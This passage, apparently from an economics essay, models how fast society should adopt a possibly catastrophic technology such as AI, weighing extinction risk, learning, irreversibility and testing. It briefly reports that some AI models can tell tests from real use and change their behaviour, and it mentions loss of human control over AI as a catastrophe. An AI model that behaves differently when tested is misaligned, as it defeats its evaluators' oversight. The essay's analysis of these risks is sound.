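In Jones's second model, ordinary growth is 2 percent, and society can accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for permanent growth of 10 percent. The highest risk worth taking is 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9 percent with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9 percent with a coefficient of 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent.

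Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would be 29 percent with a coefficient of 2 and 26.5 percent with a coefficient of 3. The result also depends on adding up everyone's welfare. With a constant number of births, doubling lifespans eventually doubles the population, and a planner who counts total welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction for the larger population alone. Jones also assumes that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people think it is worse, and their view would lower all of these figures.

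Growiec and Prettner find far lower acceptable risks. With AI-driven growth of 30 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and no change in lifespans, their figure is 0.28 percent at a coefficient of 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at 2. Much of the gap comes from how they value life. At a coefficient of 2, they implicitly value a year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. With Jones's valuation, the same scenario gives an acceptable risk of about 8 percent.

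### Adding learning to Jones's model

Jones treats the risk as known, as Koh and Sanguanmoo point out, so his planner learns nothing by waiting. To see what learning would change, suppose she starts with Acemoglu and Lensman's 20 percent probability that AI is harmful and their hazard rate of 5 percent a year. If bad news arrives while she waits, she never adopts. If she adopts a harmful AI before any bad news arrives, it kills everyone at once. The other figures come from Jones's second model.

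She should wait as long as

μ(u + λU) > (1 − μ)d,

where μ is her belief and λ the hazard rate. On the left, u is the value of a year of life and U the value of the whole future without AI. Waiting a year gives people one more year if AI is harmful, and a chance of λ that the planner finds out in time to save the rest. On the right, d is the cost of a year's delay if AI is safe.

At the start, with a coefficient of 2, u is 6, U is 325 and d is 0.67, all in years of current consumption. The left side is 4.5 and the right side is 0.5, so she should wait. She can find the best date for adoption if no bad news arrives by repeating the comparison as the belief falls and the economy grows.

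| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest risk worth taking now | The same, if AI doubles lifespans | Best wait with learning | The same, if AI doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 57% | 8 years | none |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 73 years | 14 years |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 275 years | 17 years |

With logarithmic utility, waiting eight years for information is worthwhile when the risk is 20 percent, even though Jones's planner would accept a risk of up to 35 percent. The wait has option value, as in the two-period example. With more curvature, the waits become extremely long because the economy keeps growing without AI. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so the planner demands ever stronger evidence of safety.

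The growth paradox disappears in this version. With a coefficient of 2 and no change in lifespans, raising AI-driven growth from 10 to 20 percent shortens the wait from 73 years to 66, and infinite growth would shorten it only to about 60. Extinction deprives people of the future they would have had without AI, and the value of that future does not depend on how fast AI would have made the economy grow.

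## How the speed of learning changes the best pace

The adoption paths so far use a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, so a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause its disaster. At 20 percent a year, it would take five years on average, but the chance that a disaster ever comes would still be 20 percent.

### Two effects of the hazard rate

With a higher hazard rate, a disaster would probably come sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, at any given belief that the technology is harmful, this lowers the damage threshold, so fewer sectors should be using the technology. But a higher rate also makes years without a disaster stronger evidence of safety, because a harmful technology would probably have caused one by then. After 10 such years, the belief falls from 20 percent to 13 percent if the hazard rate is 5 percent a year, and to 3 percent if it is 20 percent.

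The damage threshold depends on the chance of a disaster in the coming year. That chance starts at 4 percent with the high rate and 1 percent with the low one. It falls to about 0.7 percent in both cases by year 10, and by year 20 it is 0.1 percent with the high rate and 0.4 percent with the low one.

The table keeps everything else as in the illustration with growth of 2.6 percent.

| Hazard rate | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
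|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | year 8 | year 27 | year 43 |
| 2.5% | year 15 | year 38 | year 51 |
| 5% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 10% | year 17 | year 27 | year 32 |
| 20% | year 13 | year 19 | year 21 |

At a rate of 20 percent, adoption starts five years earlier than at 5 percent and takes 8 years instead of 25. The extra caution in the first decade does not affect this path, because the new technology is not yet good enough for any sector to use at either rate. It does affect the path if the new technology starts with a quality gap of 0.3. In that case, 5 percent of sectors should adopt immediately at the low rate, while none should adopt until year 5 at the high rate. Both paths reach 20 percent of sectors in year 10, and by year 15 the shares are 31 percent at the low rate and 80 percent at the high rate.

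With an initial belief of 20 percent, a slightly higher hazard rate calls for less adoption until shortly after the average time to disaster, and more adoption after that. At a rate of 5 percent, the change comes in year 22. This is why the slowest rollout in the table is at a middling rate. At a high rate, the disaster either happens soon or comes to seem less likely, while a very low rate adds little risk to any single year.

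Early adoption is not necessarily a sign of safety, as the first row shows. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, the planner has adopted the technology everywhere by year 43, even though she still gives it a 14 percent chance of being harmful. Of the original 20 percent chance of a disaster, 13 percentage points still lie ahead, compared with 2 when the hazard rate is 5 percent. She accepts this risk because the disaster is probably far off and she discounts the future at 4 percent a year.

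### Research that finds the harm first

In the central model only a disaster can reveal harm, so faster learning always comes with more imminent danger. Research could separate the two. Suppose that if the technology is harmful, researchers have a 15 percent chance each year of proving it before any disaster, and that every sector can still go back when they do. A quiet year is now one with neither a disaster nor a discovery. Writing σ for the yearly rate of discovery, the belief follows

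dμ/dt = −(λ + σ)μ(1 − μ).

With λ at 5 percent and σ at 15 percent, the belief falls as fast as it would with a hazard rate of 20 percent. The damage threshold still depends on μλη, because only a disaster leaves sectors stuck. Research would expose three-quarters of harmful technologies before they caused a disaster.

| Yearly danger if harmful | Belief falls as if the rate were | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
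|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 20% | 5% | year 34 | year 55 | year 64 |
| 5% | 20% | year 9 | year 14 | year 16 |
| 20% | 20% | year 13 | year 19 | year 21 |

In the second row, a planner who notices that the danger has become more imminent, but takes no extra reassurance from years without a disaster, finishes the rollout 21 years later than in the original case. In the third row, the case with research, the rollout ends 27 years earlier. Faster learning therefore brings the finish forward here by more than the extra danger delays it, so the two together still speed up adoption.

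The gain from research depends on whether sectors can act on a discovery. Schools that cannot remove chatbots after a disaster may also be unable to remove them after a convincing study. If half of all adopting sectors got stuck with the technology whenever the harm came to light, and the damage began then, a discovery would be as bad as a disaster and the path would match the one in the last row.

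Research may also miss some kinds of harm, and a clean test record is evidence only about the kinds that the tests could have found. If research can detect only half of the possible harms, the estimated probability of disaster soon comes almost entirely from the other half, and that part falls at the old rate. Adoption would then start in year 13 and end in year 34.

### Whether expecting to learn is a reason to wait

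Reassuring evidence speeds adoption once it arrives. The models described so far disagree about whether society should hold back today because it expects evidence later. In the two-period example, the prospect of learning the truth was the only reason to wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that prospect does not affect this year's choice.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein 1980) gives a general test for how the prospect of better information changes the best choice today. A decision-maker chooses something now, receives a signal, chooses again, and then learns the truth. The paper compares a more informative signal with a less informative one, holding the initial uncertainty fixed. The more informative signal spreads out the beliefs the decision-maker may hold after seeing it, without changing their average. Its effect on today's choice therefore depends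 on how the value of doing a little more today varies with tomorrow's belief. If that value is a convex function of the belief, spreading beliefs out raises its average and the decision-maker should do more today, whereas if it is concave, they should do less. If it is neither, the direction depends on the particular signals.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways but can never turn a highway back into farmland. An extra field left intact is worth something later if the news favours farms, and nothing extra if the news favours highways, because the planner can then pave it. Its added value never drops below zero, which makes it convex in the planner's belief, so the planner should pave less when better information is coming. If the choice is all-or-nothing, a planner who would wait when expecting poor information should also wait when expecting good information.

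Epstein's third case goes the other way for some people. A saver can spend money now or keep it until she knows more about investment returns. Because spending is irreversible, the prospect of better information may give her a reason to save. But she can also expect to invest better, which makes her richer on average and gives her less reason to save. With constant relative risk aversion, better information raises saving if the coefficient is below one, lowers it if the coefficient is above one, and has no effect if it equals one.

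Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied the question to products that may prove toxic, including asbestos and greenhouse gases. In their model, people consume a product in two periods, and in the second they suffer damage in proportion to all past and current consumption that has not decayed. Between the periods, scientists learn more about how toxic the product is. Gollier, Jullien and Treich ask when the prospect of that knowledge should reduce consumption in the first period.

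Two effects compete. Society will adapt better once it knows more, so it can expect to be better off later and can afford to consume more now. But its later exposure will also vary more with the news, which makes the future more uncertain from today's point of view and gives it a reason to be careful. The strength of the first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, where v is the utility of consumption. The second depends on absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information reduces early consumption if and only if

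P ≥ 2A,

provided that the risk is small or the damage can take only two values.

For constant relative risk aversion with coefficient γ, A is γ divided by consumption and P is γ + 1 divided by consumption. The condition P ≥ 2A then becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, so γ can be at most one. This excludes the values of 2 and 3 in Jones's work on extinction risk. Estimates of γ help little, because those that Gollier and colleagues cite range from 0.1 to 100.

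The condition leaves out irreversibility. They add it by forbidding negative consumption in the second period, so that society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In a numerical example, each unit consumed does damage worth either 0.8 or 1.15 units, with equal probability at first. Research can shift those odds to at most 70 to 30. With a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of this research cuts early consumption from 10 to 4 if the stock is removable, and to less than 2 if it is not. With a coefficient of 1, only irreversibility gives a reason to cut back. With a coefficient of 2, the two forces conflict, and a little more information can raise or lower early consumption, depending on how much is already expected.

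Irreversibility by itself thus favours caution in these models, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry had argued, but other effects can work against it. In a chapter on precaution, Gollier and Treich conclude that these effects leave the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" with a weak economic basis. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Acemoglu and Lensman avoid the conflict by assuming risk neutrality and that past use does no harm unless a sector gets stuck. Their model therefore cannot show whether expected research is a reason to slow down when harm builds up with exposure.

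### When precaution is irreversible too

Climate economists also noted that reducing emissions often means buying equipment that has no other use, so that money is wasted if warming turns out to be mild. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, explains that a society that expects to learn more about warming may want to emit less today to avoid lasting damage, or invest less in pollution control to avoid wasting capital.

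The two-period example can show the second risk. Suppose the technology is already in use and has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 30 in each period. A safeguard that prevents the loss costs 10 and has no resale value. Waiting one period is better than buying the safeguard now, even though buying now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Buying now saves an expected 12 over the two periods, for a net gain of 2. If society waits, everyone knows the truth after the first period, and society buys the safeguard only if the technology is harmful, for an expected gain of 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 4. If society could instead rent the safeguard for 5 a period, starting now would be better, with an expected gain of 6 compared with 5 for waiting. Buying now would also be better than waiting if an unguarded first period with a harmful technology caused additional, lasting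 damage of more than 10.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards adopting a policy when it ignores the sunk costs of regulation, and biased against it when it ignores irreversible damage. Pindyck also summarises an earlier three-period model by Kolstad in which pollution never disappears. In that model, faster learning lowers the best level of current emissions if controls involve no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower that level.

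Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his theorem cannot be used to determine whether the prospect of learning justifies larger or smaller emission cuts today. In a working paper with the same title, Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty and learning to an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less today if it may get better information later. A middle way is to choose precautions that are easy to end. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

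In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every precaution is easy to reverse, because the planner can end a sector's wait at any time. A policy that made firms scrap equipment or disband research teams would have a sunk cost, which their formula omits. Because of that cost, the prospect of learning soon would be a reason to delay the policy.

### Harm that takes years to appear

Years without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety if harm takes time to show. Suppose a harmful technology sets off a disaster at a rate of 5 percent a year, as before, but nobody notices for ten years. Twenty years with no visible disaster then show only that none had started by year 10. The estimated probability that the technology is harmful is then about 13 percent, compared with 8 percent if there were no delay. A random delay that averages ten years gives nearly the same figure.

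That 13 percent combines an 8 percent chance that the technology is harmful but the disaster has not yet started with a 5 percent chance that the disaster has started unnoticed. Putting the outdated belief into the threshold formula gives a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The first adoption moves from year 18 to year 23, and the last from year 43 to year 50. However, the formula does not account for a disaster that is already under way.

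Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, built a model around that possibility. Their planner controls a stock, such as the amount of carbon in the air or the number of people infected in a pandemic. If the stock passes an unknown limit, it triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. The planner never observes the trigger, so she has to work out the probability that past actions have already set off a catastrophe, which Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past. A fast recent rise in the stock leaves a larger legacy than an equal rise long ago, because a catastrophe triggered long ago would probably have arrived by now.

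For a planner with a large legacy, going further might trigger a catastrophe that would otherwise never happen, or worsen one that is already coming. If the damage hardly depends on the level of the stock when the catastrophe arrives, the second concern is minor, and a larger legacy makes the planner less cautious. Liski and Salanié describe this as fatalism: since the catastrophe may be coming anyway, she enjoys the benefits while she can. In their simulated pandemic with a heavy weight on the economy, she lets infections reach 50 if she is sure that no catastrophe has been triggered, and 110 if she is sure that one has. In one of their climate examples, a planner who is sufficiently convinced that she has already passed the limit never stops emitting.

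If cutting back would substantially reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes her more cautious at first. In a second pandemic, where deaths weigh more, she begins with a complete lockdown, which lasts longer if the legacy is larger. As time passes without a catastrophe, she becomes confident that none is coming and lets infections return to their initial level, but no higher.

The harm from a transformative technology may or may not grow with the number of sectors that use it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each additional sector adds to the damage after a disaster, so a suspicion that harm is already under way would be a reason to withdraw from the most dangerous sectors for a while. The model's planner never has this suspicion, so it never withdraws before a disaster. If the harm would be equally bad whether ten sectors or a hundred used the technology, withdrawing would achieve little,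 and the fatalistic case applies.

A delay before the harm also favours adoption in a simpler way, because later losses are discounted. With an average delay of ten years and a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of a loss of fixed size falls by 29 percent. This counters the case for caution that comes from weaker evidence, so slow harm does not always justify a slower rollout.

### New versions, new unknowns

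In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, whether the technology is harmful is fixed at the start, so 20 years without a disaster from early versions count in full as evidence about the latest one. One objection is that a new version may be able to do things no earlier version could, and its predecessors' record says little about the safety of those abilities. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability that the technology is harmful is 8 percent. If a new version then adds its own 10 percent chance of a new harm, the estimate rises back to about 18 percent, close to where it began.

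Liski and Salanié's model, in which the limit is unknown, strengthens this objection because each untried level of the stock is a new experiment. Suppose the limit must lie at one of ten steps, each equally likely, and crossing it causes an immediate catastrophe. The first step has a 1 in 10 chance of causing one. After five safe steps, the sixth has a 1 in 5 chance, because the limit must lie at one of the five that remain. The safe steps show that the current level is safe, but they also make the next step more dangerous. If the harm from a technology depends on crossing some level of capability, a good record is a reason to keep using what exists, but not to move on to something more powerful.

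Most technologies probably lie between a settled nature and a hidden limit, and a small change to the central model can represent this. Let ν be the chance per year that updates make a safe technology harmful. The belief then follows

dμ/dt = (1 − μ)(ν − λμ),

and instead of falling towards zero it settles at ν/λ. With a hazard rate of 5 percent and a ν of 0.5 percent, it never falls below 10 percent, however long the silence lasts.

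| Yearly chance that updates bring new harm | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 0.1% | year 19 | year 41 | year 55 |
| 0.5% | year 26 | year 95 | year 228 |
| 0.5%, with research | year 10 | year 23 | year 38 |

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an update brings new dangers, the rollout ends 12 years later. If the chance is 1 in 200, it ends almost two centuries later, and the later sectors adopt the technology only because it has become so much better than the old one. At that rate, the adoption path depends far more on how often updates bring new dangers than on the initial belief, and we can't learn that frequency from a long safe record unless the harms would have shown by now.

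The last row adds the research from earlier in this section, which has a 15 percent chance of discovery each year. The research lowers the floor under the belief from 10 percent to 2.5 percent and brings full adoption forward by 190 years, compared with 27 years when the technology's nature was fixed. The calculation assumes that researchers examine every new version as thoroughly as the first and that their old methods still detect the new harms. If discovery slowed as versions multiplied, the floor would rise.

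## Learning about harm by using the technology

In the cases discussed so far, evidence about harm comes from the passing of time or from research, no matter how few people use the technology. But if people can discover a harm only by using the technology, a society learns nothing about that harm by waiting.

Gans built a two-period model to show how much the case for delay depends on where the learning takes place.

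### A trial that society can end

In each period, society chooses the share of sectors, x, that will use the technology. Using it everywhere for one period brings a benefit b. If the technology is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Society initially believes it is harmful with probability μ. If it is harmful, society discovers this by the end of the first period with probability x, so using it everywhere reveals for certain whether it is harmful. A gain in the second period is worth a fraction β of the same gain in the first. The examples below use b = 1, d = 3 and β = 0.9.

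If society could learn nothing, it should use the technology whenever b exceeds μd, which here means at any belief below one third.

Now suppose that society can learn by using the technology and can drop it afterwards. At a belief of 40 percent, full use brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. Society then knows the truth, and has a 60 percent chance of going on to gain 1, which is worth 0.54 in advance. The trial as a whole is worth 0.34, so society should adopt the technology everywhere just to find out. In general, a full trial is worthwhile if

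μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb),

which puts the limit at 49 percent. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 90 percent, but the proof that follows leads to the plus sign.

A partial trial can be worse than adopting the technology everywhere or nowhere. If society puts the probability of disaster at 40 percent, a trial in a quarter of the sectors has an expected loss of 0.05. If the trial reveals no harm, that probability falls to one third, where society is indifferent between adopting and not adopting, so the information doesn't help it. Smaller trials also bring an expected loss without useful information, while beyond a quarter, each additional sector makes the trial more valuable. If adoption can be reversed, the best choice in this model is always to adopt everywhere or nowhere.

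### A trial that leaves adopters stuck

If sectors cannot go back, those that adopt in the first period keep doing damage after society has discovered the harm. As long as society would adopt everywhere after hearing no bad news, starting with a share x is worth

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what society would expect if it learned nothing, and the second is the value of learning. If the technology is harmful, society finds out with probability x, and the discovery protects only the share of sectors, 1 − x, that have not yet adopted it. Learning therefore has no value if no sector adopts the technology, because society discovers nothing, or if every sector does, because the discovery comes too late. This gives society a reason to adopt the technology in only some sectors at first, even if all sectors are alike.

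The best first step is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b)),

as long as this lies between zero and one and the whole plan is better than never adopting. At a belief of 30 percent, it is 59 percent of the sectors. That plan is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for adopting everywhere at once and 0.09 for leaving the technology unused in the first period. The formula in the draft contains an extra term and would give 77 percent.

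Society should adopt the technology in every sector at once if the belief is below 21 percent. At higher beliefs the best first step is smaller, falling to 41 percent of the sectors at a belief of about 37.5 percent. Above that, it is better never to adopt. The draft extends partial adoption to beliefs of up to 42 percent, but at 40 percent even the best partial trial has an expected loss of 0.09.

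### Learning by use compared with tests

Gans contrasts learning by using the technology with lab learning, where the chance of discovering the harm is fixed. He compares each kind of learning with a society that cannot learn at all, and asks whether the prospect of learning makes first-period use more or less attractive. In his table, an optimist is someone who would adopt even without learning, which in his example means someone who puts the probability that the technology is harmful below one third.

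| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

These entries give only directions. The next table shows the best share of sectors in the first period, assuming the laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful technology.

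| Belief that it is harmful | No learning | By use, reversible | By use, irreversible | Lab, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, learning by use leads a pessimist to adopt faster only at beliefs between 33 and 37.5 percent. The case for acceleration therefore depends almost entirely on being able to reverse adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's paper, concludes that there is no reason to delay if society can learn about harms only in the real world. This is too strong, because at a belief of 30 percent, 41 percent of the sectors should still wait if adoption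 is irreversible. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Gans makes the more careful claim that learning from real use "generally favours" acceleration, and that the case is stronger if society may be able to reverse adoption.

Tests can be as useful as a rollout even if they are less likely to detect harm. The 59 percent rollout has a 59 percent chance of exposing a harmful technology. In the same situation, waiting for a laboratory with a 35 percent chance of detecting the harm would be just as good, because nobody suffers damage or gets stuck with the technology in the meantime.

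### Starting small and expanding

A model with two periods allows only one trial. Gans suggests that over more periods, a pessimistic society might start with a little adoption and gain confidence with each round.

In this example, time is continuous, the discount rate is 4 percent a year, and the benefit and damage are the same as before but now accrue each year. If the technology is harmful, society discovers the harm at a rate of 20 percent a year when every sector uses it and 2 percent when a tenth do. After the discovery, no more sectors adopt the technology, but those already using it can never stop. The table gives the best share of sectors to adopt it at each belief about whether it is harmful, and adds a case in which discovery is four times slower.

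| Belief that it is harmful | No learning | Discovery at 5% a year under full use | Discovery at 20% a year under full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 20% | 100% | 89% | 47% |
| 30% | 100% | 42% | 27% |
| 35% | 0% | 21% | 20% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Small early use is now the best policy for a pessimist. With a belief of 40 percent and the faster discovery, society should start with 14 percent of the sectors. If no harm appears, it should expand to 27 percent after 11 years and to the whole economy after about 27 years. In the two-period model, a small trial was not worthwhile because it had to provide enough evidence to settle the question at once. Here it only has to provide enough to justify the next small expansion. The highest belief at which any use is worthwhile rises to 48 percent, close to the limit for a reversible trial in the two-period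 model.

Faster discovery also makes an optimist more careful. For someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent, the best share of sectors to adopt the technology falls from 89 to 47 percent, because sectors that wait a while will probably learn something about its harm.

Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, found the same pattern in a richer model. Their adopters differ in how much they stand to gain, nobody can reverse adoption, and everyone who has adopted keeps producing noisy evidence for the rest. Expanding now speeds up learning for later decisions, but waiting lets the planner use evidence still coming in from earlier adopters. Laiho and colleagues show that the prospect of learning raises the best level of adoption when people think the technology is probably bad and lowers it when they think it is probably good. The better the evidence,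 the bolder the planner should be while few have adopted and many can still benefit from the results, and the more cautious once most have adopted.

### Why adopters test too little

The planner in these examples counts what each sector learns from the others. A firm deciding for itself has no reason to count what other firms learn from it. If it tries a new technology, its competitors learn from the outcome without having to try it themselves, so each firm would rather let another go first.

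Keller and Rady's theory of unreliable machines gives exact figures for this. Suppose a safe machine costs 1 a year to run. A new machine costs nothing to run if it is good, but if it is bad it breaks down every 20 years on average, at a cost of 60 each time, or 3 a year. The discount rate is 4 percent. Firms can switch back and forth between the machines, and they see each other's breakdowns.

A single firm with nobody to learn from should try the new machine if it believes the chance that the machine is bad is below 53 percent. If ten firms cooperate, the limit rises to 87 percent, because all ten learn from one breakdown. If the ten decide separately, they all use the machine fully only once they believe the chance is 36 percent or lower. When they believe it is 50 percent, each gives the machine about 7.5 percent of its work, so the ten together test it less than one firm would alone.

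A smaller effect works in the other direction. The ten separate firms begin cautious tests at a belief of 63 percent, at which a lone firm would not test at all. A firm that gets through a period without a breakdown makes the others more confident, and it can then learn from their tests. Keller and Rady call this encouragement. It brings the first tests forward but does not make up for the later shortfall.

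If adopters cannot go back, they have even more reason to let others go first. In one example from Laiho and colleagues, a tenth of the population has adopted the technology, and the next person in line gains 0.9 if it is good and loses 0.5 if it is bad. If waiting would teach her nothing, she would adopt at up to a 64 percent chance that it is bad. Because she can learn from earlier adopters, she waits until that chance falls to 33 percent. As the noise in the evidence disappears, learning speeds up without limit under the planner but stays slow when people decide for themselves, because nobody wants to adopt first when the answer is about to arrive.

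The model in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* has a similar result for products that consumers learn about through bad news. Beyond a certain point, making it easier for consumers to learn from one another only lengthens the period in which some of them hold back. This slows adoption and leaves consumers no better off. If consumers differ from one another, they can be worse off.

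Gans notes that governments face the same temptation. Each country can learn from places that adopt AI earlier, so it has too little reason to run its own experiments.

All of this assumes that adopters bear the losses they cause. A firm that can pass much of the harm on to others has a reason to adopt too fast, and the need for information does not justify that haste. The best early adopters for society are those whose experience is informative and whose mistakes would do tolerable harm, and these may not be the firms most eager to start.

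### Harms that tests can find

Neither model fits every harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning is realistic for harms that researchers can find in tests. Gans argues that laboratory results apply to real use if the process under study works the same way there. This is why regulators can screen drugs, medical treatments and building materials in advance, and AI used for such purposes often falls under the same rules.

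Tests can also reveal some dangerous abilities of general-purpose AI. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), an AI agent placed among the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. People could learn from the competition that such an agent can find flaws in software, without releasing it to millions of users. It is harder to learn from a competition how often criminals would use the agent and how well defenders would respond.

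The same press release reports that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds in its account of the safety report that tests before deployment often do not reliably predict real-world performance. In Gans's model, both problems lower the chance that a laboratory detects the harm. At an initial belief of 40 percent, a clean result from a test with a 50 percent chance of detection lowers the belief to 25 percent, and society should adopt. If the chance of detection is really 20 percent, the same result lowers the belief only to 35 percent, which is still too high to justify adoption, so society may adopt by mistake if it doesn't know how unreliable its tests are.

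### Harms that appear only in mass use

Tests are weakest when harm depends on how people and institutions adapt. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour after millions of people have used it for years. Tests can also overstate harm. Gans points out that generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so reduce their motivation, but in the longer term it opens up new and more personal ways of learning. A laboratory test that measured only the immediate effect could delay a technology that does no harm overall.

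We learn little by waiting when harms are hard to find without real use, and Gans's argument for early use is strongest in these cases. But these harms are often hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate irreversibility with secondary schools that cannot remove chatbots, and the harm chatbots do there is also hard to find without trying them in real schools. This example belongs in the irreversible column of Gans's table, where a rapid general rollout is right only for someone who is already quite sure that the technology is safe.

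The best size for the first step depends on how much a small trial reveals. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm is proportional to the share of sectors using the technology. If small trials revealed more than that, so that the chance equalled the square root of the share, the best first step at a belief of 30 percent would fall from 59 to 41 percent of the sectors. If harm showed mainly at scale, so that the chance equalled the square of the share, the best first step would rise to 75 percent and the trial would be worth less. A trial in a few hundred schools might reveal lower marks among pupils who use a chatbot, but a trial of that size might not reveal a general loss of trust in written evidence.

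People can also learn the wrong lessons from a trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models a single firm, concludes that learning in full production favours deployment, while learning from pilots favours adopting in stages. But knowledge gained in production, like evidence about harm, may be of little lasting use if it applies only to one brittle system.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while people can still limit the damage. His model supports this advice only if there is some irreversibility or if small trials reveal a lot. Otherwise, the model calls for full adoption or none. The advice also requires a working alternative to go back to once harm becomes clear, which developers may not have if they have spent years improving a single design. Gans therefore suggests public support for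 types of AI that the market neglects.

### Harms that leave no time to react

People can learn about a technology's harm by using it only if they get a warning and survive it. Liski and Salanié compare a planner facing a possible catastrophe to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back at the first crack as long as the ice holds. The planner in their model, however, never observes such a warning.

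Suppose again, in Gans's model, that society can drop the technology after the first period, but that a harmful technology in full use also causes a one-off loss of 100 before anyone can react. The highest probability of harm at which a full trial is worthwhile falls from 49 percent to 1.8 percent, and it approaches zero as the loss grows. The option to drop the technology has almost no value because the worst of the damage comes before society can use it.

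Waiting alone does not solve this problem. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe as years pass without a disaster, even if nobody is using it. But if an AI system can cause a catastrophe only once someone is running it, we learn nothing about its safety from years in which nobody does. Society then has to rely on tests, theory, or milder failures of weaker systems, and each of these is evidence only if the more powerful system would fail in similar ways.

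A single AI model can cause all these kinds of harm at once. Releasing it to schools is a good way to learn how it affects schooling, but anyone who gains access can also try to use it for an attack. The pace that suits one kind of harm may therefore be reckless for another. Developers can reduce this conflict by testing for the most dangerous abilities before a release and limiting access during the trial. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes such a policy, in which a regulator may require a restricted trial before deciding whether to allow public release. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that society learns about both by waiting and by using it.

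## When waiting also makes the technology safer

In the models so far, research can reveal how dangerous a technology is but cannot make it safer. Waiting has further value if people can use the time to reduce the danger.

In the earlier two-period example, with irreversible adoption, a 20 percent chance of harm and no prospect of learning more, adopting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 2. If engineers spend the first period on a redesign that lowers the chance of harm to 10 percent, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. Society still doesn't know whether the technology is harmful, but the lower chance of harm is enough to justify the delay. Waiting is better than adopting at once only if the redesign brings the chance of harm below 15 percent.

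Delay can be valuable even when everyone knows the risk exactly, provided that someone does safety work in the meantime. AI safety research often makes a catastrophe less likely and also helps developers estimate how likely it is. Bostrom notes both effects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

### State hazard and step hazard

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model has no uncertainty about whether AI is the harmful kind, so the calculation includes no belief about it. Gan gives the hazard rate per month.

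The danger consists of state hazard and step hazard. State hazard grows with the time spent at a capability level, because a system in use has new chances to go wrong every month. Step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave. Gan compares them to the dangers of mountain climbing, where each day spent high on the mountain carries a risk and so does each stretch climbed.

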